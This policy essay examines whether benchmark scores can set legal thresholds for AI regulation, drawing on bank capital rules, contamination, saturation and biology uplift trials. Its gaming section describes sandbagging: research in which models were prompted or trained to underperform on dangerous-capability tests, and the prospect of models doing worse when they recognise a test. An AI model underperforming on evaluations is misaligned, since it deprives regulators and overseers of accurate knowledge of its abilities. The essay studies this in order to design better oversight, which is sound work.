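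The best argument for a fixed procedure may be that it stops developers from choosing their own. Suppose a developer can test its model in five equally defensible ways, and the results vary around their average with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the variation is random and follows a bell curve, a developer that reports only the lowest result will understate the average by about 3.5 points without falsifying anything. Hobbhahn and colleagues think their detailed instructions leave little room for this on question-and-answer benchmarks, but more room on agent tests, where the choice of tools makes a larger difference.

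A single method can also overlook risks that another would have found. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) accepts this and proposes standardising the reports rather than the methods. Each report would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they drew out its abilities, which statistics they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Canada or Singapore could then decide whether to rely on a report written for the AI Office, which is difficult while methods and formats vary. A common template would not by itself stop a developer from reporting only the lowest of five results, so the regulator would also have to require the developer to list every method it tried.

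### How far rankings carry over

Simple tests also have statistical support. *One Capability or Many?* examined 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. The plain average of a model's other eleven scores predicted about 77% of the variance in its score on one of these four. A more elaborate summary with three factors raised that to 81%, but its advantage disappeared under some other statistical methods. A regulator would probably still choose the plain average, because anyone can check it and the alternative gains at most four percentage points.

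An index can put models in a useful order even if it explains much less than 77%. Suppose that the index and the ability it stands for follow a joint bell curve with correlation r. The chance that the index puts two randomly chosen models in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

An index that explains 77% of the variance has a correlation of about 0.88 and orders 84% of pairs of models correctly. One that explains half the variance orders 75% correctly, and one that explains a quarter orders 67% correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most mistakes involve models of similar ability, so they matter little in a first sort except near the threshold.

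Hobbhahn and colleagues go further and argue that rankings generalise across benchmarks. They cite a 2024 study of image recognition by Salaudeen and Hardt, but the evidence for language models is more mixed. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated models' abilities from pairs of similar benchmarks. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for the easy and hard halves of a set of science questions, but only 0.80 for the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The paper recommends checking that two benchmarks agree before using one in place of the other.

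Part of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in how much practice models have had at each task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings agreed much more closely after every model received the same extra training for the task. A regulator could in principle require this training, but it would need permission to train the companies' models, and the test would be less simple.

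*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked five models on conversations in the EU's languages and compared that order with their order on well-known tests. Kendall's tau was 0.40 against GPQA-diamond, which means that seven of the ten pairs of models were in the same order and three were reversed. It was zero against BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Five models are too few to establish much, but the comparison should still interest European officials, because the four benchmarks in the European worked example are all in English and their ranking may not hold in Estonian.

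Krakauer's caution about mixing old and new models applies to rankings too. In *One Capability or Many?*, a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, so an index will distinguish models released two years apart much more easily than models released in the same month.

This evidence supports using an index to rank models, which suits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. It does not support a claim about harm, because none of these studies compared the scores with harm outside a test. A ranking only compares models with each other, so the models on it could all be harmless or all be dangerous.

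### Banks and their own risk models

Bank regulators have tried both simple and complex rules, and enough banks have failed to compare them. A bank pays for its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses. Regulators use two ratios to judge whether it has enough capital:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

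risk-based ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

Safer assets count for less in the risk-based ratio. A bank with €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of mortgages has a leverage ratio of 4%. If the rules give mortgages a risk weight of 50%, its risk-based ratio is 8%. If the bank may use its own model, and that model produces a weight of 20%, the ratio rises to 20%, although the bank is no safer than before.

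*The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), describes how banks came to use such models. The first agreement from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, was published in 1988. It had 30 pages and five risk weights, and a supervisor could do the sums on paper. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own models for trading risks. Basel II extended this to loans in 2004 and encouraged it with lower capital requirements. The number of calculations for a large bank rose from single figures to several million, often based on 20 to 30 years of data, which barely covers one cycle of crises.

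"The Dog and the Frisbee" takes its title from the way a dog catches a frisbee. The dog runs so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant, and it needs no physics. Haldane and Madouros tested whether a similarly simple rule would have worked for about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. The risk-based capital ratios of these 37 banks were not significantly different from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference that was very unlikely to be due to chance.

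The result reversed in a sample of about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-based ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not reliably do so. Haldane and Madouros suggest that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets because the ratio ignores risk. They also suggest that risk weights may work better for small banks with simple businesses. The first explanation should worry an AI regulator, because a benchmark could also lose its predictive value once companies have a legal reason to care about the score.

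Haldane and Madouros also tested how much data a complex rule needs. They fitted a model with several indicators of a bank's health to random samples of the American banks and used it to predict failures among the others. When fitted to 100 banks, it did worse than every single-indicator model and worse than assuming the same risk for every bank. When fitted to 1,000, it beat that assumption but still did worse than a single measure of liquidity, the share of assets that a bank holds in cash or can quickly turn into cash.

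Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, explain such results with a standard formula:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a rule makes because it is too simple to fit the facts. Variance is the error it makes because it was fitted to one sample and would have come out differently with another. A complex rule has little bias, but it has many numbers to estimate, and with few cases the error from variance can outweigh the reduction in bias. This is a reason to prefer the plain average of benchmark scores to the European formula, whose weights come from only 33 models, some with faulty results.

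Aikman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 116 large banks, 42 of which had failed. Using the best cut-off for each ratio, they measured the gap between the percentage of failed banks it flagged and the percentage of survivors it wrongly flagged. The gap was about 40 percentage points for the leverage ratio and about 22 for the risk-based ratio. They also drew up a checklist of four figures, which flagged 82% of the failed banks but also half of the survivors. A regulator could accept that many false alarms when choosing which banks to inspect, but not when choosing which to close. The checklist missed Wachovia, an American bank with a healthy leverage ratio and many risky mortgages.

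These comparisons are weaker evidence against banks' own models than they seem. Aikman and colleagues note that the risk-based ratios in their data used the few fixed weights of the 1988 agreement, so the leverage ratio had beaten another fairly simple rule. They had to use simulations to study internal models. When a simulated bank estimated its risks from five years of data, its losses exceeded its capital ten times as often as the rules intended, whereas under the simpler rules they never did. But the model required only two-thirds as much capital, and it did better than the simple rules for the riskiest loans. For a typical set of company loans, it needed roughly 20 years of data to reach the intended standard.

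### A floor under the models

Regulators had more direct evidence that banks' models disagreed. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical set of loans to governments, banks and companies. For a bank with a risk-based ratio of 10%, the choice of model could move the ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though 22 of the 32 banks were within one point. The banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but disagreed on how risky each one was. Similarly, AI benchmarks can rank models better than they can measure how dangerous each one is.

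The models did capture real differences in risk, which the Committee found explained up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights between banks. Some of the rest probably reflected self-interest. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically under-reported risk after the new rules came in, and did so more when they had more to gain. An earlier working paper by Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' estimates. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. A rule that lets AI developers design their own evaluations could have the same effect, because a large company can afford more specialists to design them.

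The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) set out a compromise. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure that the standard weights would give. If the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's models produce €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. It must also maintain a leverage ratio of at least 3%. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reported that disagreement over the level of this floor on risk-weighted assets had delayed the agreement by a year, so the 72.5% figure partly reflects bargaining as well as statistics.

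Few critics of complexity wanted to rely on the leverage ratio alone. The Bank of England's summary of the speech, *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), describes a proposal to put the leverage ratio on an equal footing with the risk-based ratio. In a published reply, also titled *The Dog and the Frisbee*, De Gregorio (2012) agreed that simple rules are generally better but added that they are not always possible. In the simulations by Aikman and colleagues, a model with a floor did better than either approach alone on all but the riskiest loans. Its losses never exceeded capital, and it generally needed less capital than the standard weights.

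An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by letting developers use their own evaluations to argue for lighter duties, but only down to a minimum set by their benchmark scores.

### Where the comparison fails

Researchers could test the leverage ratio and count the failures it missed because dozens of large banks and hundreds of small ones had failed. Catastrophes caused by AI models are too rare to test a benchmark index in the same way. A shortage of data is a reason to prefer a formula with few numbers to estimate, but a simple formula can give stable results and still be wrong, and researchers couldn't detect the error without more data.

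The leverage ratio is also mathematically related to bank failure. A bank whose capital is 4% of its assets becomes insolvent if it loses more than 4% of those assets. A model's score on GPQA-diamond has no such mathematical relation to an attack on a power grid.

Banking has a milder version of the same problem. Large companies and other banks rarely default, and the Basel Committee concluded that banks could not reliably model loans to them. In 2017 it withdrew the most flexible modelling option for those loans. An AI regulator has at least as much reason to distrust a developer's own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, but that doesn't make a benchmark score a good substitute. The regulator could check the benchmark against more common, less serious outcomes, such as minor security incidents, but it would then have to assume that a benchmark that predicts small harms also predicts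 large ones.

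## How benchmark scores come to mislead

Quite apart from whether a benchmark can forecast harm, it can give a wrong picture of what a model can do today. The Joint Research Centre, which published the European formula, has also published a list of the ways this happens. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks and sorted the problems into nine groups:

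- missing records of who wrote the questions, and how;
- weak construct validity, including benchmarks that never define what they measure;
- neglect of the social setting in which people will use a system;
- narrow scope, with most tests in English, on text and run only once;
- commercial pressure to publish high scores rather than explain weaknesses;
- gaming, contamination and deliberate underperformance;
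- benchmarks that become standards because researchers cite them, whatever their quality;
- saturation, as models improve faster than the tests;
- dangers that nobody thought to test for.

Eriksson and colleagues began with well-cited critiques and followed the citations, so their review lists problems that can occur but doesn't estimate how common they are. Other researchers have measured several of these problems, and most of the problems have at least a partial remedy.

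### Benchmarks that models outgrow

Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark as saturated once the top three models are within one percentage point of the maximum score, or ceiling. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, however, even a perfect model will score only about 95% and the benchmark will never count as saturated, so they would let the regulator lower the ceiling. They thought that HumanEval, one of the four tests in their worked example, might already have been saturated in May 2025, five months before the study came out.

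Scores become less informative well before that point. Suppose that all the questions are equally hard and that a model's score rises with its ability along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The number of questions it takes to tell two similar models apart is then proportional to

1 / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the fraction they get right. At p = 0.99 the regulator needs about 25 times as many questions as at p = 0.5. The same is true at p = 0.01, so a benchmark works best while the models get roughly half the questions right.

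Models can now pass through that range in a few months. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts models into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In early May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported only 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% with the standard software, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% with the adapted software.

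A regulator that revised its list of benchmarks every April and October could have found ARC-AGI-3 too hard to distinguish between any models in April and, on the adapted setup, too easy for the best model by October.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, has lasted somewhat longer. The best score in the benchmark's paper, from January 2025, was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The later run allowed tools, which may explain part of the rise.

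Saturation causes problems for a legal threshold. If the reference model is already near the maximum on every test, a much stronger model cannot score much higher, and a few careless errors can put an equally strong one below the threshold. Saturation also hides further increases in danger. OpenAI advertises a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so its next model can't score higher even if it is far better at breaking into systems.

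The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, which has drawbacks of its own. A finer scoring rule can sometimes keep the old benchmark useful for longer. ARC-AGI-3 also counts the actions a model takes, which helps distinguish among models that finish every game. This will not help for long, since GPT-6 Astra already used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

### Questions that models have already seen

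Contamination can raise a model's score without improving its ability. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but solved none of those added later. This is an extreme result from an old model, but developers have been slow to publish the checks that would show how newer models compare. In October 2024, another group found that only nine of 30 models came with any report on the overlap between training data and test questions.

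A small leak can matter near a threshold. If a model would get a fraction p of the questions right by itself, and a fraction c of them have leaked, its expected score is about

p + c(1 − p),

assuming that it answers every leaked question correctly. The invented model in the European worked example got 45% on GPQA-diamond and fell just short of the threshold. Seven leaked questions out of 198 would on average be enough to push it over. The error can also go the other way. If the reference model is the contaminated one, the threshold will be too high, and a capable model with clean training data may escape the stricter class.

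A hidden set of similar questions can reveal contamination, because a model that does much better on the public set has probably seen some of it. With 198 questions in each set and scores near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about five percentage points, so the gap has to reach about ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. To detect a five-point gap as reliably, the regulator would need about 800 questions in each set. Writing that many graduate-level science questions would take a lot of work, and small leaks would still go unnoticed.

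ARC Prize uses a "semi-private" set of tasks for the scores above. According to ARC Prize, one prize-winning entrant in its 2026 contest reported that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. Secret questions do not stay secret forever, though, because the developer receives them whenever a tester runs a model on the developer's servers. The secure test environments that the Commission is building could slow the leak if companies let the Commission run their models there.

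### High scores for customers, low scores for regulators

Eriksson and colleagues connect gaming with Goodhart's law, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A score reflects both a model's ability and how thoroughly its developer prepared it for the test. When little depends on the score, developers prepare their models to a similar degree, and the ranking mostly follows ability. Once money depends on it, some developers prepare much harder than others. If preparation varied as much as ability and the two were unrelated, the score would explain only half the variance in ability and rank about a quarter of model pairs in the wrong order.

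Much of this preparation is legitimate. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers from training on the test questions, but a developer could still train on thousands of similar ones and has strong commercial reasons to do so. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an earlier version of ARC-AGI.

A legal threshold gives the same company a reason to want a lower score. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call "sandbagging", is not hard to do. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did, while their results on harmless tests stayed about the same. The researchers also succeeded in training models to hide a particular ability or to aim for a chosen score.

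Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage sandbagging, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor model. That should deter a large drop on tests that customers follow. It is a much weaker deterrent near a threshold, where losing two points on one test may be enough to fall below it and few customers would notice. Most customers also don't care how well a model does on questions about weapons. The proposed three-step screen makes sandbagging even easier, because a model that falls just short of 65% on MMLU-Pro never takes the other tests.

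A company could also advertise a score from its best setup and give the regulator a lower one. The rule that the regulator's own result prevails helps, and officials could ask the company to explain any gap between the two scores. But rerunning the test would not expose a model trained to do badly, because the regulator would be testing the same model. A hidden test set would help if the developer had trained the model to fail particular questions, but not if it had suppressed the model's ability in a whole subject. For such cases, Hobbhahn and colleagues rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers. Models may also underperform without being trained to if they recognise a test.

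Extra training can sometimes recover a hidden ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say this might work where people can supply good examples, such as known software vulnerabilities. They do not expect it to work for abilities that no human has, because nobody could write the examples.

### Why a low score does not set a limit

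A model can score below its actual capability even when no one is trying to hide what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt, other tools or more attempts.

The main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. After a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

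Repeated attempts matter because a real attacker can usually make them. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

A benchmark that allows one attempt per task can badly understate what an attacker who keeps trying would achieve. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In practice the chance may be lower, because a model may make the same mistake every time.

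The results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the test setup can affect a current model's score. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% on the standard setup to 99.9% on the adapted one, while the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to $19,000. Both runs cost far more than the $1,000 limit that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest. On the standard setup, the score also depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but more reasoning did not always raise it. The model scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 17.5% at the "low" setting.

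OpenAI had complained about the standard setup before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's own software. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it tests every model the same way to keep comparisons fair. Since September, ARC Prize has published results from both kinds of setup.

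A regulator probably needs results from both a common setup and the best available one. A common setup is reasonable for ranking models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues say they do not need the best possible tools because they only want to compare models. That holds if better tools help all models about equally, which a regulator would have to check. The result from the best available setup is more relevant for judging danger, since an attacker has no reason to use the common one.

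Barnett and Thiergart write that a failed test is not by itself strong evidence that a capability is absent. How strong it is depends on how often evaluators miss a capability that is there. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous capability, and let m be the chance that the evaluators fail to bring it out if it does. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the capability is

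πm / (πm + 1 − π).

Suppose that π is 20%. If evaluators miss half of such capabilities, the probability that the model has the capability after a failed test is 11%. If they miss one in 20, it is 1.2%. A regulator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm would restrict the model whenever this probability exceeds 1%, which includes both cases. A failed test therefore lowers the probability, sometimes by a lot, but the regulator needs an estimate of the miss rate, m, to know by how much, and a benchmark score does not provide one.

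The problem is more manageable when the concern is people misusing a model. Evaluators then only have to find what an attacker could get the model to do. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think these advantages would probably let evaluators outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a government's hackers. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, most of the advantage disappears. For a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to confirm that they have.

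A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one to outside experts. A developer would have to explain why it believes it brought out the model's full ability, and why a model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous ones. If the experts found the reasons inadequate, regulation could stop further development. The penalty would be drastic, since Barnett and Thiergart concede that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions. Disclosure would be useful even without this penalty, because a regulator could see how many attempts, which tools and how many hours of work went into a low score.

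### Dangers that the questions leave out

All of this assumes that the benchmark has questions on the relevant subject. *Bench-2-CoP* examined how far widely used benchmarks cover the 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. The researchers chose five benchmarks that five large developers had cited in their public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer benchmark would do better. The six benchmarks had 194,955 questions in total, and the largest was MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

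Nobody could label that many questions by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Experts first labelled a sample of 597. Three models then labelled the same sample, and the researchers measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and then labeled the full set.

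On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. These averages weight the six benchmarks equally so that MMLU's size does not dominate the result, and one question can count in several categories. No questions concerned a model's ability to evade human oversight, to copy or improve itself, or to automate AI research, three capabilities that are central to losing control of a model. Only five questions concerned autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 concerned cyber attacks.

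The large shares are less trustworthy than the small ones. The labelling model counted a factual question as a test of hallucination even where a wrong answer would show only that the tested model didn't know the answer, so MMLU supplied more than 80% of the questions in that category. It also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of hallucination, 1,852 as tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, and 1,855 as tests of reliability. Difficult academic questions are unlikely to measure a tendency to do harm, so the labelling model probably gave most of them the same set of labels by mistake.

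The check against experts is weak evidence about the rarest categories. If only 31 questions in the whole collection concern cyber attacks, a sample of 597 would have about a one in ten chance of including any, so the experts may never have seen one. Even so, labelling errors can't easily explain the overall gap. If the model had missed nine out of ten questions on cyber attacks, the true number would still be only about 310, or 0.16% of the total.

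The choice of benchmarks matters more. *Bench-2-CoP* left out benchmarks for programming and mathematics. It included safety tests for social bias and false statements, but none devoted to hacking or weapons, and none of the confidential evaluations that some companies commission. Its results therefore show that six mainstream benchmarks measure almost nothing related to loss of control, but tests for it may exist elsewhere. *Bench-2-CoP* recommends either one new benchmark built around the Code of Practice or a set of specialised ones for the largest gaps. The second option seems more practical, because a test of hacking needs a simulated network, while a test of knowledge about weapons needs experts and secure storage for the questions.

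### Deciding which benchmarks to trust

Even when a benchmark's questions cover the right subject, a model can answer them correctly for the wrong reason. Eriksson and colleagues describe a system that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A regulator can look for such shortcuts by changing details that should not affect the answer and seeing whether the score falls.

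Benchmarks labelled as safety tests can also mislead. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that scores on many such tests rise with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety. Before using a safety score, a regulator should check whether it adds information beyond the model's general capability score.

Popularity is another poor guide to a benchmark's quality. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that more than 100 citations could indicate that researchers accept a benchmark, although they admit such indicators are arbitrary. Eriksson and colleagues advise against relying on citation counts. Developers often introduce a benchmark alongside a new model. If the model becomes popular, other researchers use the benchmark to compare their own models with it, whether or not the benchmark suits that purpose. Of 24 leading language-model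 benchmarks examined in one study, only four came with code to reproduce the results.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot yet be the only or main source of the assurance policymakers want. They want regulators to have a standard way of judging whether a benchmark deserves trust, though not necessarily standard benchmarks. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) turns these conclusions into advice, recommending benchmarks with thorough documentation, clearly defined tasks and scoring rules, and a range of cultural perspectives. It says benchmarks should test abilities that matter in the real world, which may take trials with human participants, and should cover images and sound as well as text. It also advises evaluators to study a model's errors as well as its successes, update the tests as models improve, and change the questions often enough to prevent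 gaming and contamination.

Some of this advice conflicts. Full transparency makes a benchmark easier to game, and frequent changes make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. A regulator could ease the first conflict by publishing how it wrote and checked the questions, how many errors it found and how it scores the answers, while keeping the current questions secret. It could release each set of questions after retiring it, so that companies and outside researchers could check past scores.

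## Checking benchmarks against what people achieve

Even a benchmark with sound and secret questions measures only what a model does alone. Many of the harms that worry regulators would also require a person to ask the model for help, understand the answer and act on it. To find out whether a high score means more danger, researchers have to compare what people achieve with and without the model.

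### The steps of validation

Researchers begin by defining a measurable outcome, such as whether a beginner completes three laboratory tasks within eight weeks, because "helps with biological weapons" is too vague to measure. They must specify who the participants are, what resources they have and what counts as success, since a model that helps a student a great deal may hardly help a professor.

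The researchers then register a prediction before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they could make a dozen comparisons and present the most striking one as the one they had planned to make. Ideally, they would use a formula to calculate the prediction from a benchmark score. Without one, they can ask experts or practised forecasters.

The next step is to measure the outcome on people and tasks that played no part in the prediction. In an uplift trial, researchers assign some people to work with an AI model and others to work without it, preferably at random, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. If p₁ is the share who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it, there are three common ways to express the effect:

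difference = p₁ − p₀

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If the success rate rises from 50% to 75%, the difference is 25 percentage points, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 3. A reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio can therefore badly overestimate the effect. The two ratios are close only when success is rare. A regulator also needs the difference in percentage points, since doubling a tiny chance of success may matter much less than doubling a substantial one.

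Researchers have to repeat this work when models change, partly because the old result goes out of date and partly because one trial cannot validate a benchmark. A trial of one model yields only one score and one effect. To learn how the effect grows as the score rises, researchers need trials of several models with different scores. The trials so far fall well short of that, but they do test the common assumption that a model with expert scores will give a beginner something like an expert's abilities.

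### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates.

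All participants received four hours of training in the use of AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

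The five tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and three of them form the core of that work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that, for safety, participants produced a virus that cannot replicate by itself and is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

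Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. Results for the separate tasks were more mixed:

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
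| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The gap was widest for growing cells, where the group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session, where 80% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the other group. This is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers made several such comparisons and the people who stay to the end of a trial may differ between the groups.

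Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent comparisons, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at many steps. A statistical model that allowed for this gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Another analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose the pooled analysis only after the trial, because so few people had finished. AI seems most likely to have helped modestly, but the range includes no help at all.

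The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling, from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2). It could hardly have missed a very large effect, though, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%.

### What forecasters had expected

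The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions before the results were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27% with AI models.

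The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%. The groups are too small to establish that one kind of expertise produces better forecasts than another, but a regulator should probably not assume that specialists in a dangerous field will be the best judges of how much AI helps beginners in it.

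The forecasters' more serious error was about how many people would succeed with AI. A true success rate of 27%, their median forecast, could not plausibly have produced only four successes among 77 people. Their median forecast of 12% without AI was closer, since a true rate of 12% could quite easily have produced the five successes seen among 76 people. The forecasters were also less clearly wrong about how much AI would multiply the success rate, because their two medians imply a factor of 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval for the risk ratio (0.24 to 2.62).

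Benchmarks had given the forecasters some reason for high expectations. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as one of the trial's authors notes in an article for METR. Strictly, the trial refuted the forecasters' judgement and not the benchmark, because nobody had published a rule for converting that score into a laboratory success rate. But a regulator who infers danger directly from the score makes a similar judgement, usually without writing it down beforehand.

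Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecast would be 0.7%.

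These figures roughly link a test result to a probability of harm, which benchmarks do not do. But they rest entirely on opinion, and outbreaks of that size are too rare for anyone to check them. A regulator could use them to judge how much a trial result should matter, but not to set a threshold.

### Why a computer-based study found more

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with models of about the same generation. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices got about 5% right with only the internet and just over 17% with AI models. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is nearer 3.4.

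On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions, the novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts who used only the internet scored 22%. However, novices with similar chatbots were no more likely than other novices to finish Active Site's core tasks.

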